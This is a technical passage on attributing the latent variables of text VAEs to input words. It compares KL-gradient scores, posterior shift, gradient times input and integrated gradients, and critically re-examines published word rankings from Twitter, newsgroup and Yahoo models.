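Long, Cao and Cheung (2019) show when this is a risk in *On Posterior Collapse and Encoder Feature Dispersion in Sequence VAEs*. Their standard model, trained on the Yahoo questions, had a KL term of 0.0 nats, an estimated mutual information of 0.0 between text and z, and no active latent dimensions out of 32. They attribute part of the problem to the encoder, whose final state depends mostly on the last few words, so different texts end up with similar states and the decoder gains little from z. When they replaced the final state with each coordinate's maximum over all positions, the KL term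 rose to 3.7 nats, the mutual information rose to 2.5, and nine dimensions became active. The change also gives early words a shorter route to the posterior, which can alter their gradients. A ranking from either model would be easier to judge if these three measurements were reported with it.

A high KL term is not enough to show that the latent variables encode information about the text, either. Kim and colleagues warn that it can simply result from bad optimisation. In the model with the maximum, the KL term exceeds the mutual information by 1.2 nats. In theory this difference is the distance between the prior and the average posterior over all texts, an offset that carries no information about any particular text. The offset still affects the weights in the KL gradient. If μ₁ lies between 1.9 and 2.1 for every text, and μ₂ between −1 and 1, the first dimension gets the larger weight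 although it hardly distinguishes one text from another. A learned prior can remove this offset by moving its mean in that dimension to 2.

### Changing the latent coordinates

The KL term has an advantage over simpler scalars such as the norm of z because it doesn't depend on the choice of latent coordinates. Arvanitidis and colleagues argue that this choice is arbitrary in generative models generally. If z is transformed by a smooth invertible function that preserves the prior, and the decoder first undoes the transformation, the model assigns the same probability to every text. They conclude that ordinary distances in the latent space have no fixed meaning.

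An invertible change of coordinates for z, applied to both the prior and the posterior, leaves the KL term and its gradient at every token unchanged. The KL term is the average of log(q(z|x)/p(z)) over samples from the posterior. Stretching or squeezing space around a point multiplies both densities there by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. The posterior shift is also a KL divergence, so it has the same property.

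The norm of z changes when the origin moves. If we add 5 to the second latent coordinate in the worked example and subtract it again before the decoder, the posterior mean becomes (2, 5) and the prior mean (0, 5), but the KL term and the texts the model generates stay the same. When the posterior variance is negligible, input saliency reduces to the gradient of the norm of the mean. The size of this gradient falls from 0.5 to about 0.19 for token A and rises from 0 to about 2.8 for token B, which reverses their ranking.

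Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that label-free importance scores stay the same when the latent space is rotated or reflected, or when its axes are swapped. Moving the origin or stretching an axis can change the inner product and therefore the scores.

### Words that also move the prior

In a dialogue model whose prior depends on the conversation so far, an earlier word reaches the KL term by two paths, one through the posterior and one through the prior. If the variances do not respond to the word, the two contributions in a latent dimension add up to ((μ − m)/τ²)(∇μ − ∇m), where m and τ are again the prior's mean and standard deviation. Take a single latent dimension with μ = 2, m = 0 and σ = τ = 1, and one-dimensional embeddings:

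| Effect of the word | ∇μ | ∇m | KL-gradient score | Posterior-shift score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the posterior only | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Moves the prior only | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Moves both the same way | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Moves them in opposite ways | 1 | −1 | 16 | 1 |

The word that moves only the prior has a KL-gradient score of 4 even though it doesn't affect the posterior. This cannot happen with a fixed prior, because a high score then always means that the word moves the posterior.

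The gates in Serban and colleagues' models make the opposite error more likely. Their posterior mean is (1 − α)m + αμ̂, where μ̂ is the new estimate and α the gate, so a word that moves the prior usually moves the posterior too. Substituting this into the sum of the two paths gives

α² ((μ̂ − m)/τ²)(∇μ̂ − ∇m).

Suppose α = 0.1, μ̂ = 2, m = 0 and τ = 1, and a word moves the prior mean at a rate of 1 without affecting μ̂. The posterior mean then moves at a rate of 0.9, but the KL gradient is only −0.02 and the KL-gradient score is 0.0004.

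Words in the final utterance have no path through the prior. The Twitter conversations have about 16 such words on average, if utterances are of similar length. These words are ranked for the same five places as the other 78 or so, whose scores reflect both paths.

A simple correction is to hold m and τ constant when differentiating the KL term, which keeps only the path through the posterior. In a model with gates, m and τ should be held constant only where they act as the prior, because m also feeds into the posterior mean and a word does influence the posterior that way. The correction restores the guarantee that a high score implies movement, but tokens like B still score zero.

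### Encoders that add up embeddings

The score loses its meaning in an encoder that begins by adding up word embeddings, as Serban and colleagues' document model does, because it then ranks words only by how often they occur. A word w that occurs n_w times has the gradient n_w v, where the vector v is the same for every word, so its KL-gradient score is n_w²‖v‖². Later layers affect only v, so even an untrained encoder produces the same ranking, as long as v isn't zero. If each occurrence of a word instead has its own gradient, as in a recurrent encoder, every token in the document gets v and they all tie. For the Reuters news corpus, Serban and colleagues replaced each count n with log(1 + n), which narrows the gaps between words but preserves their order.

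Multiplying the gradient by the input fixes this. The inner product of n_w v with the word's embedding e_w is n_w(e_w·v), which depends on both the word and its count. Suppose a document contains "launch" once and "the" three times, with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). Let v be (2, 0.1) for the Gaussian KL term and (0.1, 1) for the piecewise one.

| | "launch" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| KL-gradient score, Gaussian term | 4.01 | 36.09 |
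| KL-gradient score, piecewise term | 1.01 | 9.09 |
| Gradient times input, Gaussian term | 2 | 0.3 |
| Gradient times input, piecewise term | 0.1 | 3 |

The KL-gradient score is nine times as high for "the" as for "launch" in both groups of latent variables. Gradient times input ranks "launch" first for the Gaussian term and "the" first for the piecewise term. Setting a word's embedding to zero changes the sum in the same way as deleting the word, so gradient times input estimates, to first order, how much the KL term would fall if the word were absent.

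The problem arises only if no nonlinear operation comes before the addition. A recurrent encoder processes each embedding together with its running state, so different positions receive different gradients. Averaging the states afterwards, or taking their maximum, as Long and colleagues do, therefore avoids the problem.

### Changing the embedding coordinates

The KL-gradient score depends on the coordinates used for the embeddings, though not on those used for the latent space. This is because the norm of a gradient is a rate of change per unit of distance, and the unit of distance in an embedding space is arbitrary.

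The simplest case is an encoder that first multiplies each word's embedding by a number specific to that word. If A's embedding becomes ten times as long and A's multiplier a tenth as large, the encoder's output stays the same for every text, but A's embedding must now move ten times as far to change the output by the same amount. A's gradient shrinks to a tenth of its size, and its score falls from 1.0 to 0.01, below C's 0.04.

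Most encoders have no such multipliers, but they have the same freedom because they begin by multiplying every embedding by a shared weight matrix, which can compensate for any stretching applied to all words at once. If we stretch all embeddings tenfold along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the matrix shrinks that direction tenfold, the output is still the same for every text. A's gradient lies entirely in this direction, so A's score falls to 0.01. C's gradient lies only partly in it, so C's score falls from 0.04 to about 0.026, and C now ranks above A. The training objective has the same value for both versions of the model, so it gives no reason to prefer either ranking unless training also penalises large weights.

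S_t has the same weakness because it also uses lengths in the embedding space. Gradient times input does not, because stretching an embedding shrinks its gradient by the same factor and leaves their inner product unchanged. But it does depend on where the zero point of the embedding space is. Adding the same vector to every embedding can change gradient times input, even when the bias of the encoder's first layer is adjusted to keep the output the same. In the earlier example, gradient times input was −0.2 for A and 0.6 for C. Adding (0, 2) to both embeddings changes A's value to 1.4 and leaves C's the same. In an encoder that adds up embeddings, zero stands for an absent word, which is a reason to prefer the original zero point. That reason does not apply to a recurrent encoder, which treats a zero embedding like any other input.

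### Small steps and whole words

All of these scores describe the effect of moving an embedding by a very small amount, and larger moves can rank the tokens differently. If the means respond linearly, moving token A's embedding a distance r in its steepest direction raises the KL term by r + 0.125r², and moving token B's the same distance raises it by 4.5r². The increase is larger for A when r is small, consistent with the gradients, but larger for B beyond r ≈ 0.23. At r = 1, the KL term rises by about 1.1 nats for A and 4.5 nats for B, even though B's KL-gradient score is zero.

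In this example the error comes from curvature in the KL term. Curvature in the encoder can be worse. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), rises from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends, where it is said to saturate. Suppose that a token's embedding is a single number e, that the only latent mean is μ = 2 × sigmoid(e), and that σ = 1. At e = 10, μ is about 1.9999 and its derivative about 0.00009. The three scores are then

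- KL-gradient score: about 0.00000003
- posterior-shift score: about 0.000000008
- gradient times input: about 0.002.

All three suggest that the token hardly matters. But replacing it with a token at e = −10 would reduce μ to almost zero and remove nearly all of the 2 nats in the KL term. Integrated gradients can detect such an effect if the path from the reference input crosses the steep part of the curve.

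The effect of saturation depends on the encoder. Serban and colleagues used the softsign function, v/(1 + |v|), in their models of Reuters news and Portuguese web pages. Its slope is 1 at v = 0 but less than 0.01 at v = 10. For the newsgroup posts, whose words they ranked, they used rectifiers with a learned slope for negative inputs. The slope of these rectifiers does not shrink as inputs grow in magnitude. Their dialogue encoders are gated recurrent networks, whose sigmoid gates can saturate.

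Even without saturation, almost every point near a word's embedding corresponds to no word. The nearest other word is some distance away, and the encoder may behave quite differently there. The posterior shift for an actual substitution is easy to compute by running the encoder on both texts and inserting the two posteriors into the exact formula, but the result depends on the substitute. Replacing the saturated token with one at e = −10 shifts the posterior by about 2 nats, while replacing it with one at e = 5 shifts it by about 0.0001 nats.

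## Word rankings in trained text models

Two early studies used input gradients to find out what the latent variables of trained text models encode. In 2016, Serban and colleagues counted high-scoring words in conversations and newsgroup posts, and in 2018, Kim and colleagues measured saliency in questions and answers from Yahoo. Both found patterns that are easy to interpret, and some of the differences are far too large to be chance, but neither study has a control that rules out simpler explanations for the patterns.

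### Gaussian and piecewise variables on Twitter

The answer to "when do you want to meet?" might be any day of the week. A good model should assign probability to several separate answers and little to whatever lies between them. A piecewise latent variable can do this because its distribution can have several peaks, whereas a Gaussian has only one and leaves the decoder to separate the answers. Serban and colleagues hypothesised that piecewise variables would capture the aspects of a conversation that have several distinct possibilities, and tested this with the KL-gradient score.

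*Multi-Modal Variational Encoder-Decoders* (Serban, Ororbia and colleagues, 2016) first reported the Twitter rankings in December 2016, presenting them as a main result. When Serban and colleagues published the work at EMNLP, a language processing conference, in September 2017, they put the rankings in an appendix.

They trained two dialogue models on 749,060 Twitter conversations. The first had 100 Gaussian latent variables per utterance, and the second, a hybrid, had 100 Gaussian and 100 piecewise ones. To make the decoders use the latent variables, they hid a quarter of the preceding words during training and gradually raised the weight of the KL term from 0 to 1. They then counted how often each word ranked in the top five across the test conversations, with separate rankings for the hybrid's Gaussian and piecewise variables.

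The published counts cover 38 words in four groups. Adding them up gives these totals:

| Group | Gaussian-only model | Hybrid, Gaussian | Hybrid, piecewise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (11 words) | 102 | 159 | 290 |
| Events (11 words) | 125 | 186 | 329 |
| Sentiment (8 words) | 557 | 586 | 311 |
| Acronyms, punctuation and emoticons (8) | 2,179 | 2,901 | 2,155 |

In the hybrid model, all 22 time and event words were in the top five more often for the piecewise variables than for the Gaussian ones. "Night" was in the top five 31 times for the Gaussian variables and 68 times for the piecewise ones, and "school" 16 and 50 times. Most of the other words were in the top five more often for the Gaussian variables, such as "thank" (153 and 29) and "love" (101 and 38). Serban and colleagues concluded that the piecewise variables encode words about time and events, while the Gaussian variables encode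 sentiment, acronyms, punctuation and emoticons.

Two of the 38 words go against this pattern. "Cool" is nearly tied, with 28 Gaussian and 29 piecewise appearances. The full stop differs much more, with 558 Gaussian appearances and 1,009 piecewise ones, more than the 619 piecewise appearances of all 22 time and event words combined.

### How much of the Twitter pattern is chance

Each column has 46,995 places, so neither can have higher counts simply because its gradients are larger. Words within a column are harder to compare because some are used more often. An exclamation mark has 951 Gaussian appearances and "sunday" has 2, but exclamation marks are also far more common on Twitter.

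Many of the counts are tiny, and Serban and colleagues report no significance test. If appearances are independent, the difference between two counts has a standard deviation of about the square root of their sum, which gives a rough test. For "tuesday", with 3 and 7 appearances, the difference is only 1.3 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The difference is 3.7 standard deviations for "night", 4.2 for "school" and 9.2 for "thank". The full stop's difference is more than 11 standard deviations in the wrong direction, so chance does not explain that exception either.

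Serban and colleagues also give no rule for choosing the words in their table, and anyone who searches a long list for words that lean one way can find some that seem to belong together. The days of the week are the best evidence against this objection because they are a closed set and all seven are in the table. Each day appears more often in the piecewise ranking than in the Gaussian one. The totals are 87 and 48, a difference of 3.4 standard deviations.

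The counts also depend on how other words score. Suppose that a conversation's five highest Gaussian scores are between 5 and 9, and that "night" scores 4, so it is outside the Gaussian top five. With a piecewise score of only 2, it could still be in the piecewise top five if most other words score below 1. The counts would then associate "night" with the piecewise variables, although its Gaussian score is twice as high.

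Punctuation could explain this gap only if it displaced time words unusually often. Exclamation and question marks fill 1,802 places in the Gaussian ranking and 746 in the piecewise one, but the difference is small relative to the total. If those 1,056 extra places went to all other words in proportion to their counts, the Gaussian count for "night" would rise only from 31 to about 32. We can't check most other words this way, because the 38 words in the table fill only about 8% of the Gaussian places and 7% of the piecewise ones. The time and event words distinguish the two groups of variables, but they fill only 1.3% of the piecewise places, so we can learn little from them about what the piecewise variables mostly respond to.

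### Whether the shape of the distribution matters

Adding piecewise variables to the Gaussian-only model made time and event words more frequent in the Gaussian ranking. Time words rose from 102 appearances to 159, and event words from 125 to 186. The piecewise variables have still higher counts for these words, but if they had taken over the encoding of time, we would expect time words to have become less frequent in the Gaussian ranking.

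The counts also do not show that multiple peaks cause the difference. Any two groups of latent variables in one model might specialise during training, even if both were Gaussian. A model with two separate groups of 100 Gaussian variables would test this. If its time words also collected in one group, the shape of the distribution would not be the explanation. This control would also have 200 latent variables, like the hybrid, while the Gaussian-only model has 100.

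Ranking words with an untrained model as a control would show how much of the ranking comes from the architecture and the frequency of words. The gates on the Gaussian variables would have to be opened first, because they start at zero, which makes every Gaussian gradient zero. Training the hybrid again from different random starting weights would also help, since the second run might divide the words differently. Serban and colleagues report neither control. They repeated the analysis with L1 norms and found similar patterns, but this only tests how they turned each gradient into a score. It does not remove the effect of earlier utterances on the prior.

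In the 2016 version, Serban and colleagues tested the models' output by computing the probability of different one-word replies to a question. They used weekdays as replies to "when do you want to meet this weekend?" and event words such as "school" and "wedding" as replies to "where are you going tomorrow?" The hybrid gave the relevant replies substantially more probability than the Gaussian-only model, and also more than two models without latent variables.

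This evidence is useful because it concerns the decoder's output, which the KL-gradient score ignores. However, it comes from only two questions, and it compares whole models, so the advantage could come from the extra 100 latent variables. The probabilities for the models with latent variables are also lower bounds estimated from 10 samples, and one model's bound may be looser than the other's.

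Human raters scored the two models' replies about the same. Three people rated each model's two top-ranked replies in 45 conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. The hybrid's first-ranked replies averaged 1.93 and its second-ranked replies 2.04, against 1.88 and 2.13 for the Gaussian-only model. The replies were also about equally diverse. If the two models do encode different things, this had little effect on the general quality of their replies.

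### Newsgroup posts

Serban and colleagues also ranked words in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from online discussion groups. They compared a Gaussian-only document model with a hybrid whose piecewise variables had five bars each. The hybrid fitted the posts better, with a test perplexity of 566 against the Gaussian-only model's 651.

| Word or group | Gaussian-only model | Hybrid, Gaussian | Hybrid, piecewise |
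|---|---|---|---|
| Time (30 words) | 973 | 731 | 1,006 |
| "today" | 46 | 27 | 71 |
| "late" | 41 | 45 | 31 |
| "night" | 49 | 12 | 18 |
| Names (14 words) | 452 | 742 | 382 |
| "jesus" | 28 | 87 | 39 |
| Adjectives of nationality and religion (13 words) | 321 | 212 | 332 |
| "american" | 50 | 12 | 40 |

(The published table lists "months" twice, and the totals here count it once.)

Of the 30 time words, 27 again lean towards the piecewise variables. The exceptions are "hour" and "moment", each with 17 Gaussian and 16 piecewise appearances, and "late", with 45 and 31. Chance could easily produce each of these three differences. Twelve of the 13 adjectives also lean towards the piecewise variables, and "french" is tied. All 14 names lean towards the Gaussian variables.

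The word groups are looser than on Twitter. The time words include "order", "back" and "continue", which often have nothing to do with time. Among the names, "jesus" and "hitler" probably indicate a subject, but "keith" and "mike" may identify frequent contributors to a newsgroup, because posts often end with the writer's name.

Here, unlike on Twitter, time words appeared less often in the Gaussian ranking when piecewise variables were added, dropping from 973 appearances to 731. In 2016, Serban and colleagues wrote that this "might indicate a shift in responsibility" between the two kinds of variable. In the 2017 version, which has the same counts, they treat the shift as established and infer that piecewise variables are "better equipped to handle certain latent factors".

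The counts for individual words support the cautious version. "Today" fits the idea of a shift well, since its Gaussian count fell from 46 to 27 and its piecewise count is 71. "Night" fits poorly because it fell from 49 in the Gaussian-only model to 12 in the hybrid's Gaussian ranking and reached only 18 in the piecewise ranking, so it lost more in the first than it gained in the second. "Year" fell even further, from 60 to 17, with a piecewise count of 21. Nine of the 30 time words, including "week" and "months", became more frequent in the Gaussian ranking.

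The hybrid's design also limits what a shift could mean. According to the 2016 version, Serban and colleagues got the best perplexity by averaging the Gaussian and piecewise variables before passing them to the decoder, and they reported the results of that design. The decoder therefore receives only the average, so its input stays the same if a Gaussian variable rises by 0.2 and its piecewise partner falls by 0.2. The encoder may respond to names and time words through different variables, but the averaging removes any record of which kind of variable a signal came from before it reaches the decoder.

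It is also unclear how Serban and colleagues obtained these rankings. Their document encoder adds up word embeddings, so the score as they define it would rank words by frequency alone, and they do not explain how they avoided this. They describe the documents as training documents in the 2016 version of the paper and as test documents in the 2017 version, but report identical counts in both. The newsgroup results are therefore weaker evidence than the Twitter results, which come from a recurrent encoder.

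Repeating the Twitter analysis would also be difficult. The julianser account on the code-sharing site GitHub provides the dialogue code in *hred-latent-piecewise*, with instructions for training models, generating replies and scoring them, but not for the gradient analysis. Twitter's terms of service allowed the release of tweet identifiers only, so anyone repeating the work would have to download the conversations again. It would be easier to analyse the account's trained models for technical-support conversations about Ubuntu, an operating system. Their training data is available in full, and training a new model takes about two weeks.

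### Output saliency on Yahoo questions

Kim and colleagues approached the problem from the decoder's side. Their output saliency measures how strongly z affects the prediction of each token x_t:

E ‖ ∂ log p(x_t | x_<t, z) / ∂z ‖.

Here x_<t stands for the tokens before x_t, and E is an average over five samples of z from the approximate posterior. A token has high output saliency if a small change in z can greatly change its log-probability. Because the norm is taken before the average, gradients that point in opposite directions in different samples do not cancel, whereas they can in input saliency.

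Each text was a question followed by its answer, and the texts averaged about 80 tokens. Kim and colleagues analysed their best model, which refines the encoder's output with 20 optimisation steps. Its KL term was 7.19 nats, so it avoided the posterior collapse that affected their standard model. But that is only about 2% of the 327.5 nats the model uses to encode a whole text. z therefore could not record most of the words, and we would expect it to encode a few general properties.

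In individual examples, the first word of a question, such as "what", "how" or "why", had high output saliency, which suggested to Kim and colleagues that z encodes the type of question. The end-of-text token also had high saliency, which they took as a sign that z encodes length. Across the test set, output saliency averaged 0.32 for left parentheses and 0.24 for right parentheses. A right parenthesis is easier to predict once the decoder has produced a left one, so the prediction depends less on z.

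Averages over the test set showed broader patterns:

- Nouns, adjectives, verbs and numbers had higher output saliency than conjunctions, determiners and prepositions.
- Tokens near the start of a text had much higher output saliency than later ones.
- Rare tokens had higher output saliency than common ones.
- Output saliency and the log-probability of a token had a correlation of −0.51, so z mattered more for tokens that were hard to predict.

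These averages avoid the problem of small counts because the test set has 10,000 texts. The main difficulty is that the four properties are correlated. Nouns are usually rarer and harder to predict than prepositions, and the first words of a text are hard to predict because little comes before them. Kim and colleagues plotted saliency against each property separately, so we cannot tell from the plots whether z encodes something about nouns as such or helps wherever the preceding words are not enough to predict the next one.

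### The effect of predictability

Part of the relation with log-probability follows from the definition. A decoder gives every word in its vocabulary a score, a_v, and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which takes exponentials and divides by their sum. Let p be the probability of the token that actually occurs. The gradient of its log-probability is then

(1 − p) × (∇a_x − average of ∇a_v over the other words),

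where a_x is the score of that token, ∇ is the derivative with respect to z, and the average weights the other words by their probabilities. As p approaches 1, the factor 1 − p approaches 0 and takes the output saliency with it. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.99 and the expression in the second pair of brackets stays the same, output saliency falls to a fiftieth.

A very predictable token will therefore tend to have low output saliency whatever z encodes. This could explain some of the gap between content words and function words, because a function word such as "of" is sometimes almost certain from its context. It cannot explain differences among tokens that are all hard to predict. At the average token log-probability of −4.10, p is about 0.017 and the factor 1 − p is already 0.98. Comparing nouns and prepositions with equal probabilities would show how much of the gap remains.

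The end-of-text token is more informative because it had high output saliency despite being much easier to predict than the average token. Its log-probability averaged −1.61, a probability of about 0.2. Predictability would lower its saliency, so the high value must come from a strong response to z. z plausibly encodes length, although it might instead encode something related, such as whether the question calls for a short factual answer or a long explanation.

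The high saliency of early tokens also has more than one possible explanation. Kim and colleagues' decoder has less context at the start of the text, which makes z more useful there. Position is also confounded with content, since the question always comes before the answer. Alternatively, z may store the first few words instead of encoding the question type. The decline along the text can't simply come from z fading out of the running state, because the decoder receives z again with every token.

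### Input saliency on the same texts

Output saliency concerns what the decoder uses. To measure which input words shape z, Kim and colleagues also computed input saliency, which is based on the gradient of the norm of z with respect to the encoder's word embeddings. They plotted it by part of speech, position and frequency, and described the results as "qualitatively similar" to those for output saliency.

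If that is right for position, it is notable, because an untrained recurrent encoder would respond most to the last words. The encoder is an LSTM, a recurrent network that uses gates to control how much of its memory carries over from one token to the next. With small random weights, these gates keep about half of the memory at each step, so the gradient for a word ten tokens before the end would be about a thousandth of the gradient for the last word. An encoder that responds most to the first words of an 80-token text must have learned to preserve them. For parts of speech and word frequency, we would need the input saliencies of an untrained encoder to know what to expect.

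The optimisation steps make input saliency incomplete in this model. They start from the encoder's output and adjust the posterior to suit the text by running the decoder on the same words. The encoder's embeddings affect only the starting point, so a derivative with respect to a word's encoder embedding does not include any influence the word has on z through the later steps. In the extreme case where the steps reach the same posterior from any starting point, every input saliency would be zero, although z would still depend on the text.

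Kim and colleagues' model was probably far from this extreme. Without the 20 steps, its KL term was 6.65 nats instead of 7.19 and its perplexity was 62.0 instead of 60.4, so the encoder's output was already a useful posterior. But these figures are averages over texts, so they do not show how far the steps moved z for any particular text. Kim and colleagues' own reservation was that the norm of z is a crude measure.

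They also tested whether z preserved anything recognisable by sampling from the posterior of an existing text and letting the decoder write a new text from that sample, with low randomness in word choice. About half of the new texts were related to the originals in some way. This is direct evidence that z carries some information about content, but the relatedness was judged informally, and the test does not show which of the original words were responsible.

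## Agreement with masking and with other readings

The word rankings from Twitter, newsgroups and Yahoo would be more convincing if an independent method that measures the same thing picked out the same words. An input gradient measures how the text affects z. Several other ways of interpreting latent variables measure what can be recovered from z, or what the decoder does with it, so one of them may disagree with a gradient even when both are right.

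### Masking the highest-scoring inputs

Masking comes closest to the question that input gradients address. One replaces the inputs with the highest scores, runs the encoder again and measures how far its output has moved. Crabbé and van der Schaar did this for label-free importance, which weights each entry of a representation by its current value. They tested three networks:

- a denoising autoencoder for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits
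- a recurrent autoencoder for ECG5000, a set of heartbeat recordings
- a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, that learns to represent altered copies of the same photograph alike.

The masking test replaced the pixels or time steps that an attribution method scored highest in each test example with values from a reference input x̄, and measured the Euclidean distance between the old and new representations. The first few replacements moved the representation sharply, and later ones added less. For every attribution method tested, replacing the highest-scoring inputs moved the representation significantly further than replacing random ones. Integrated gradients did best on all three networks.

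Random choice is a weak baseline, however. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black background, and replacing them changes nothing if the reference image is also black, so any method that finds the pen strokes will beat random choice. Comparing high-scoring stroke pixels with other stroke pixels would be a harder test.

None of the three networks is a variational autoencoder, so there was no σ to account for. In a variational autoencoder, the posterior shift would be a better measure than Euclidean distance, because the same change in a mean matters more when σ is small.

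### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, introduced earlier as an example of a complete method, averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference input to the actual one. For a scalar F, the score of input coordinate i is

(x_i − x̄_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα,

where α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual input. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a few dozen points on the line, each of which needs a backward pass. A token's score is the sum over its embedding coordinates.

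Completeness means that the scores add up to F(x) − F(x̄), and it follows from the chain rule. As α increases, F changes along the line at the rate Σ_i (x_i − x̄_i) ∂F/∂x_i. The integral of this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 equals both the total change in F and the sum of the scores.

Averaging gradients along a line from a reference to the input helps with saturation. In the earlier example of a saturated token (μ = 2 × sigmoid(e), σ = 1, e = 10), gradient times input was only about 0.002. With a reference of e = −10, the token's integrated-gradients score for the KL term is about 2 nats, nearly the whole term. But the score depends heavily on the reference. It is about 1.5 nats with a reference of e = 0, and only 0.03 nats with e = 5, because the line from 5 to 10 misses the steep part of the curve.

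The choice of scalar still matters. In the earlier worked example with tokens A, B and C, μ = (2, 0), σ = (1, 1), and B affects only μ₂. If the means respond linearly and each token's reference embedding is a distance of 1 away, replacing A lowers μ₁ by 0.5, replacing C lowers it by 0.1, and replacing B raises μ₂ from 0 to 3.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior shift when only this token is replaced | 0.125 | 4.5 | 0.005 |
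| KL-gradient score | 1.0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients, label-free scalar | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Integrated gradients, KL term | 0.85 | −4.5 | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients, posterior shift (sign reversed) | 0.15 | 4.5 | 0.03 |

Label-free importance misses B even with integrated gradients, because it weights μ₂ by its value for the original text, which is 0. Applying integrated gradients to the KL term finds B. B's attribution is negative because the KL term is lower with B than with its replacement. This method can also fail, as in the earlier example of a mean that moves from 1 to −1.

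Applying integrated gradients to the posterior shift avoids both problems. The plain gradient of the posterior shift is zero at the original text but not elsewhere on the line. The scores in the last row add up to 4.68 nats, the posterior shift from replacing all three tokens at once.

Integrated gradients beat the other methods in Crabbé and van der Schaar's tests, but all of those methods used the label-free scalar and could have missed inputs like B. Integrated gradients may also have had an advantage, since the paper's notation suggests that the integration path started from the same reference input that supplied the masked values. A test with different replacement values would show whether the lead depends on this shared reference input.

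### A masking test for text

The same test would work for the KL-gradient score, although neither Serban and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues ran it on their text models.

1. Run the encoder on a text and record μ and σ.
2. Replace the five tokens with the highest scores and run the encoder again.
3. Compute the posterior shift from the exact formula for two Gaussians.
4. Do the same for five other tokens from the same text, and repeat over many texts.

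The other tokens should resemble the top five in frequency and position. A recurrent encoder may respond strongly to the last words of any text, so a score that only favoured late words would beat random choice. In a dialogue model, the comparison should use only the posteriors before and after masking, since an earlier word can change the KL term by changing only the prior.

Recording the change in the KL term would also be useful. If the top five words change the KL term more than other words do but don't move the posterior further, the gradients are accurate and the KL term is the wrong scalar for measuring influence on z. If they do neither, the gradients probably don't predict the effect of replacing whole words.

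Masking a token also requires choosing what, if anything, to replace it with. Deleting the token shortens the text and moves every later word forward by one position, so the posterior may shift because of the new length. Replacing it with the unknown-word token keeps the length the same. The encoder has seen that token in training, but perhaps never five times in one short sentence. Another option is to substitute several real words in turn and average the posterior shifts.

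Replacing tokens one at a time and replacing them together can give different results. If a text mentions both "dog" and "puppy", the encoder's output may barely change when either word is replaced but change a lot when both are. Replacing the top five tokens together measures their joint effect, while a list of scores gives each token a separate number.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The main objection to masking is that it produces inputs unlike anything in the training data. Masking five words in a sentence may move the posterior a long way because the resulting sentence is strange, whichever words are missing. Comparing the result with that of a random mask of the same size only partly solves this problem, because removing a verb and its subject damages a sentence more than removing "the" twice.

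Masked text can be made more natural by using replacements that fit the context, such as words sampled from a language model, but the test then measures what a word adds to its context. In a text about San Francisco, a language model that sees "San" will usually put "Francisco" back, so the average posterior shift will be close to zero even if the encoder relies heavily on "Francisco".

Another reply is to train the encoder on masked inputs so that they become familiar. Crabbé and van der Schaar's MNIST network comes close to this because it is a denoising autoencoder, which learns from corrupted images. But retraining a text model that never saw masks produces a different encoder, whose word rankings may differ from the original's.

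The same objection applies to input gradients. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every training example. An encoder could compute μ = x₁, μ = x₂ or the average of the two, and all three would behave identically on real data. Their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). Replacing x₁ with zero removes all of μ in the first, none of it in the second and half of it in the third. Gradients and masking agree here, and both describe the encoder correctly. But they describe its behavior on inputs that never occur, and training did not determine that behavior. Words that nearly always appear together raise the same problem.

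### Agreement among attribution methods

Researchers can also compare attribution methods with each other, or with a model that provides its own explanation. *siVAE* (Choi, Li and Quon, 2023) makes both comparisons on single-cell data, where each input is the measured activity of one gene. Its model has a second encoder and decoder that give each gene a position in a latent space. These positions, called loadings, show how strongly each gene is associated with each latent dimension of the cells. An extra term in the training objective keeps a gene's measured activity close to the inner product of its loadings and the cell's latent vector.

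The model was trained on 177,376 cells from fetal livers, with two latent dimensions. Its loadings had a median Spearman correlation of 0.73 with the attributions from three methods: saliency maps, gradient times input, and DeepLIFT. (Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical.) DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference input and passes the differences backwards through the network. With DeepLIFT alone, the median correlation was 0.98.

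The high correlations don't support input gradients, because Choi and colleagues applied the attribution methods to the decoder, measuring how the latent dimensions affect the reconstructed genes. When they applied the same methods to the encoder, the results strongly disagreed with the decoder results. They concluded that attribution methods should be used on decoders, which map the latent space back to the genes, and that interpreting the encoder is inappropriate.

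That conclusion is right for their purpose, which was to find the genes that vary along each latent dimension, but it doesn't show that the encoder's gradients are wrong. In the example with two equal inputs, the decoder has to reproduce both, so its derivatives are both 1, while the encoder can use either input and ignore the other. Many genes have closely correlated activity, so this could explain at least part of the disagreement. An encoder gradient would then correctly identify the gene that the encoder uses but miss others that z describes equally well.

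Choi and colleagues also used the attributions to judge Gene Relevance, a method for interpreting the latent spaces of cells without a neural network. Its results were consistent across its own settings (median correlation 0.84) but correlated only weakly with the attribution methods (0.11) and the loadings (0.14). They took the low correlations as evidence that Gene Relevance is less accurate, which assumes that the attribution methods are a gold standard. They justify this assumption by citing validation in other applications.

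Crabbé and van der Schaar trained four encoders on MNIST for different tasks (reconstruction, denoising, filling in missing parts, and classification) and made importance maps for each with the same attribution method. The maps from different encoders had average Pearson correlations of 0.31 to 0.44. If two attribution methods agree only this well on a single encoder, changing the method alters the map about as much as changing the encoder's training task.

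For text rankings, the overlap between two top-five lists is often more informative than a correlation over all words. Two methods can both give hundreds of common words little importance, which raises the correlation, and still rank different words at the top. Two random lists of five words from a 94-word Twitter conversation would share about 0.27 words on average, so sharing even two would be well above chance.

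Computing time limits such comparisons. For 1.3 million brain cells and 27,998 genes, training siVAE took 2.5 days, about half the time needed to train an ordinary variational autoencoder and run the fastest attribution method. Choi and colleagues left integrated gradients out of some timing tests because it was too slow. The attribution methods they compared need a separate calculation for every latent dimension or every gene, whereas the KL-gradient score needs one backward pass however many dimensions z has.

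### Attention from latent variables to words

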